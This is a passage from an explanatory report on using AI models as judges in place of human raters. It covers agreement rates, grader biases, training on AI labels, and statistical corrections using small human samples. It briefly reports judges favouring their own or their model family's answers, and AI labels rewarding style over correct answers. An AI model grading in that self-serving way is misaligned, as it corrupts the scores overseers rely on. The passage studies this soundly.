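| Whether professional work met factual criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Whether answers to a memory test were correct | 90.6–92.9% | 92.7% |
| Whether a model's or a professional's work was better | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Scores for business questions, within ten percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |

The top row comes from *MKA* (2026), a benchmark whose rubrics list things like computed values and required fields. These leave little to opinion, and all three raters agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. The memory test figures come from *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) and are based on a random sample of about 100 answers. The judge agreed with each of two people about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

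The third row is for GDPval, where Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when only one side declared a tie. The five-point gap between the automated grader and the experts may understate the difference, because much of the agreement could arise by chance. If wins and losses were equally common and nobody declared a tie, chance would produce 50% agreement. On that assumption, the automated grader's agreement was only about three-quarters as far above chance as the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert graders.

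*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the source of the last row, also used a model to write the rubrics. Experts first wrote their own rubrics and scores, then reviewed the automated versions. They rated all the automated rubrics and 96% of the automated grading as at least mostly acceptable. But the AI judge's score differed from the expert's by more than ten points in 60% of cases, so the experts' standard for "acceptable" was fairly loose.

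An AI judge may agree better with the average score of a group of experts than with any one expert's scores. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three graders with tax backgrounds agreed fully on only 3 of 20 statements. The judge's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the averaged human scores, which means that about 86% of pairs were in the same order in both, ignoring ties. But the averages are not very reliable. The study reports a reliability of 0.367 for a single grader, and by the Spearman-Brown formula an average of three would reach only 0.63.

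*EuroExec* (2026), a test of decisions that European executives make, used human experts as its main graders. The researchers also tried one leading model as a judge, and it showed the biases that earlier studies had described. But as the original experts become unavailable, it becomes harder to add newer models without repeating the whole study.

### Position, length and self-preference

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges for 12 biases. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, scored 66.0 for susceptibility to length bias and 52.8 for position bias, compared with an average of 35.2 across all 12. Stronger models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of them.

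Swapping the order of the answers corrects much of the position bias, but length bias is harder to correct because longer answers may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the judge's choices alone can't establish whether it prefers longer answers for their length or their quality, however many choices a developer collects. The developer can use a few trusted human ratings to test whether a length correction makes sense. The developer can also show the judge plain and elaborate versions of the same content, so that any difference in scores must come from the presentation.

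Judges also tend to favour their own answers, and a rubric doesn't fully prevent this. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias on HealthBench, which tests health conversations using rubrics written by physicians. Google's small model Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points. Gemma judges also tended to overrate other Gemma models, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

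The automated grader for OpenAI's GDPval, which was based on GPT-5, may have had the same problem. It agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference. Part of the reason may be that good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, since the experts also agreed less with each other about capable models.

### Training on AI labels

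Lee and colleagues tested whether AI judges could replace human raters in training as well as evaluation. They trained small PaLM 2 models by reinforcement learning, using reward models built from either human choices or an AI judge's choices. People then compared both versions with a model trained only on example answers.

| | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the example-trained model, summaries | 71% | 73% |
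| Preferred to the example-trained model, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the top two rows could easily be due to chance. In direct comparisons, people preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time. For harmlessness, AI labels worked better than human labels. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

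Lee and colleagues found that the AI judge agreed with people's choices between summaries 78% of the time, compared with an estimated 73–77% agreement between people. This comparison favors the judge because they kept only pairs for which the human rater was highly confident.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment at the Chinese company Tencent, used ChatGPT's choices to train a model on a wider range of tasks, with more worrying results. People preferred the new model's answers more often, but the share they considered satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, equivalent to 11 of the 240 test prompts. The answers had become more appealing in style but were less often correct.

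ChatGPT's labels explain much of this. They matched human judgements 78% of the time on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where ChatGPT tended to reward detail and style over the right answer. Li and colleagues then had ChatGPT check each final answer against a known solution before comparing the reasoning. Agreement rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. After training, the share of satisfactory answers was 2.08 percentage points higher than before, a difference of only five prompts out of 240.

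Developers now combine human and AI feedback. Lambert recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data eventually. Several open models, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, rely on model-generated preference data, while Nvidia has combined human preferences from Scale AI with AI feedback. Some research supports sending the hardest examples to people and the rest to an AI judge. Anthropic has an AI judge compare answers against a written set of principles, its "constitution", so people decide the principles rather than judging each comparison.

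Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. The claim about noise fits the evidence on how often raters disagree. The claim about bias is more doubtful, because raters share a preference for confident and flattering answers. Human data has low bias mainly when the aim is to learn what people like.

A small set of human ratings can also improve an AI judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 3,349 human labels to train a simple program that reads a judge's internal activity instead of its stated verdict. This raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.3%, while retraining the whole judge on the same labels lowered accuracy to 65.9%.

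### Correcting many AI ratings with a few human ones

A developer doesn't have to choose between a large set of biased AI ratings and a small set of human ones. A method called prediction-powered inference combines them:

estimate = AI's mean score on all answers + mean of (human score − AI score) on the answers rated by both

Suppose a judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers. People rate a random 400 of them, with these results:

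| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 268 | 12 | 280 |
| Human: fail | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

In this sample the judge passed 80% of answers and the people passed 70%, so the judge's pass rate was ten points too high. Subtracting ten points from its 78% pass rate on the full set gives a corrected estimate of 68%. The human ratings alone would have given 70%, but the judge's scores suggest that the sample contained slightly better answers than the full set. Using both sets of ratings reduces the typical error from about 2.3 percentage points to about 2.

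The developer can improve the estimate slightly by giving the AI ratings less weight when they predict the human ratings poorly. The best weight here is about 0.7, which makes the estimate 70% + 0.7 × (78% − 80%) = 68.6%.

With the best weight and a practically unlimited number of AI ratings, the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the human and AI scores:

share of human ratings still needed = 1 − ρ²

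In the example, ρ is 0.60, so a developer would need 64% as many human ratings for the same precision. The table shows how many ratings would give the same precision as 1,000.

| Correlation | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.6 | 640 |
| 0.71 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 98 |

An AI judge can agree with human raters on most answers even when its ratings have zero correlation with theirs. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random, the judge will agree with the correct ratings on 90.5% of the answers. Its average rating will also equal the model's true accuracy. But the ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong, so they don't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

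The correction works only if people rate a random sample. If they rate only the cases that are difficult for the judge, the difference between their scores and the judge's won't apply to the easy ones. Sending hard cases to people may improve training data, but a developer who wants to correct a model's score still needs a separate random sample. The corrected score will also reflect any bias that the human raters share.

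*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a correction to a judge's scores that works for one model may not work for another. A judge might score one model ten points too high and its competitor accurately. A developer comparing the two then needs human ratings of both, and of each new model added to the comparison.

### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, the squared correlation between its ratings and human ratings can't exceed 0.5. Even unlimited AI ratings can then reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most half.

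The result assumes that each answer either passes or fails, that people rate a random sample, and that the correction method is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge is right about at least half of the answers, but no more often than the model being evaluated is right. Dorner and colleagues have in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about 100 of the answers. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones is then 0.44, and the developer still needs 56% of the human ratings. In the worst case, all the judge's mistakes are on the wrong answers, so it passes everything and saves no human ratings. If the judge makes as many mistakes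 as the model, the best possible saving approaches a half as the model gets closer to perfect, but never exceeds it.

In tests on MMLU with pass-or-fail scores, Dorner and colleagues found that AI judges reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction was often well under half. Having the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped, but Llama 3.1 405B still couldn't reduce the labels needed by more than half when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

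The limit loosens when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many can reduce the number of human ratings needed to as little as a quarter, and one that makes a tenth as many can reduce it to as little as a twentieth. A judge can be this much more accurate when a strong model judges a weak one, when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

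*MKA*'s rubrics seem to make work easy to check. The work met about 70% of the criteria by weight, while the judge disagreed with people on under 4% of ratings. The judge's kappa of 0.911 is close to its correlation with human ratings if both pass about the same share of the criteria. That correlation would cut the human ratings needed by about 83%. For GDPval, 65.7% agreement would imply a correlation of only about 0.31 if wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, and the grader would then save about 10% of the expert ratings. A developer could get far more from a judge by first turning a broad question into factual checks, provided that the checks still cover what matters.

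The same mathematics applies to human raters who are cheaper but less accurate than experts. If crowdworkers' majority vote is right less often than the model they are judging, their ratings can reduce the number of expert ratings needed by at most half. As models improve, this gives developers a reason to replace crowdworkers with experts, even if they don't use an AI judge.

### What happens to the raters' work

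AI labelling can reduce the amount of harmful text that people read. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label hateful text from nine models. People checked only 900 of the new texts, 100 from each model, and the AI labels matched theirs 87.6% of the time. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to find harmful answers among the responses to 14,000 prompts. This produced about 1,000 useful examples for safety training without people having to sort through all the responses.

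Neither study measured what workers saw before and after. Even if workers read less harmful text in total, the job could get worse for those who remain. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 passages are harmful. If people read everything, a tenth of what they read is harmful. If an AI judge handles the clear cases and sends people 1,000 doubtful passages, half of them harmful, they read half as much harmful text in total. But someone who still reads passages all day will see five times as much of it per hour. To protect workers, an employer would have to limit each person's exposure as well as the total.

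The remaining human work is moving towards writing standards and checking how AI judges apply them. For GDPval, OpenAI's models screened each submitted task for problems such as missing files, but experts could reject the models' suggestions and made the final decision on whether a task was accurate. Each task received an average of five human reviews.

Models may also take over some of the rubric-writing from experts. Writing a separate rubric for every training prompt is expensive, so developers commonly have a model do it. Lambert prints one such prompt for science questions, which asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with points for each and deductions for common mistakes. The model also gets a reference answer to work from. An expert might supply the reference answers, review a sample of the rubrics and look for criteria the model left out.

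Checking an AI judge against human ratings takes fewer people than having humans rate every answer, and most of them need specialist knowledge. The work is also irregular, because a developer needs new human ratings when it changes the judge or tests a new model, not for every answer the judge scores. A generalist who now rates chatbot answers full time can't count on moving into this work.
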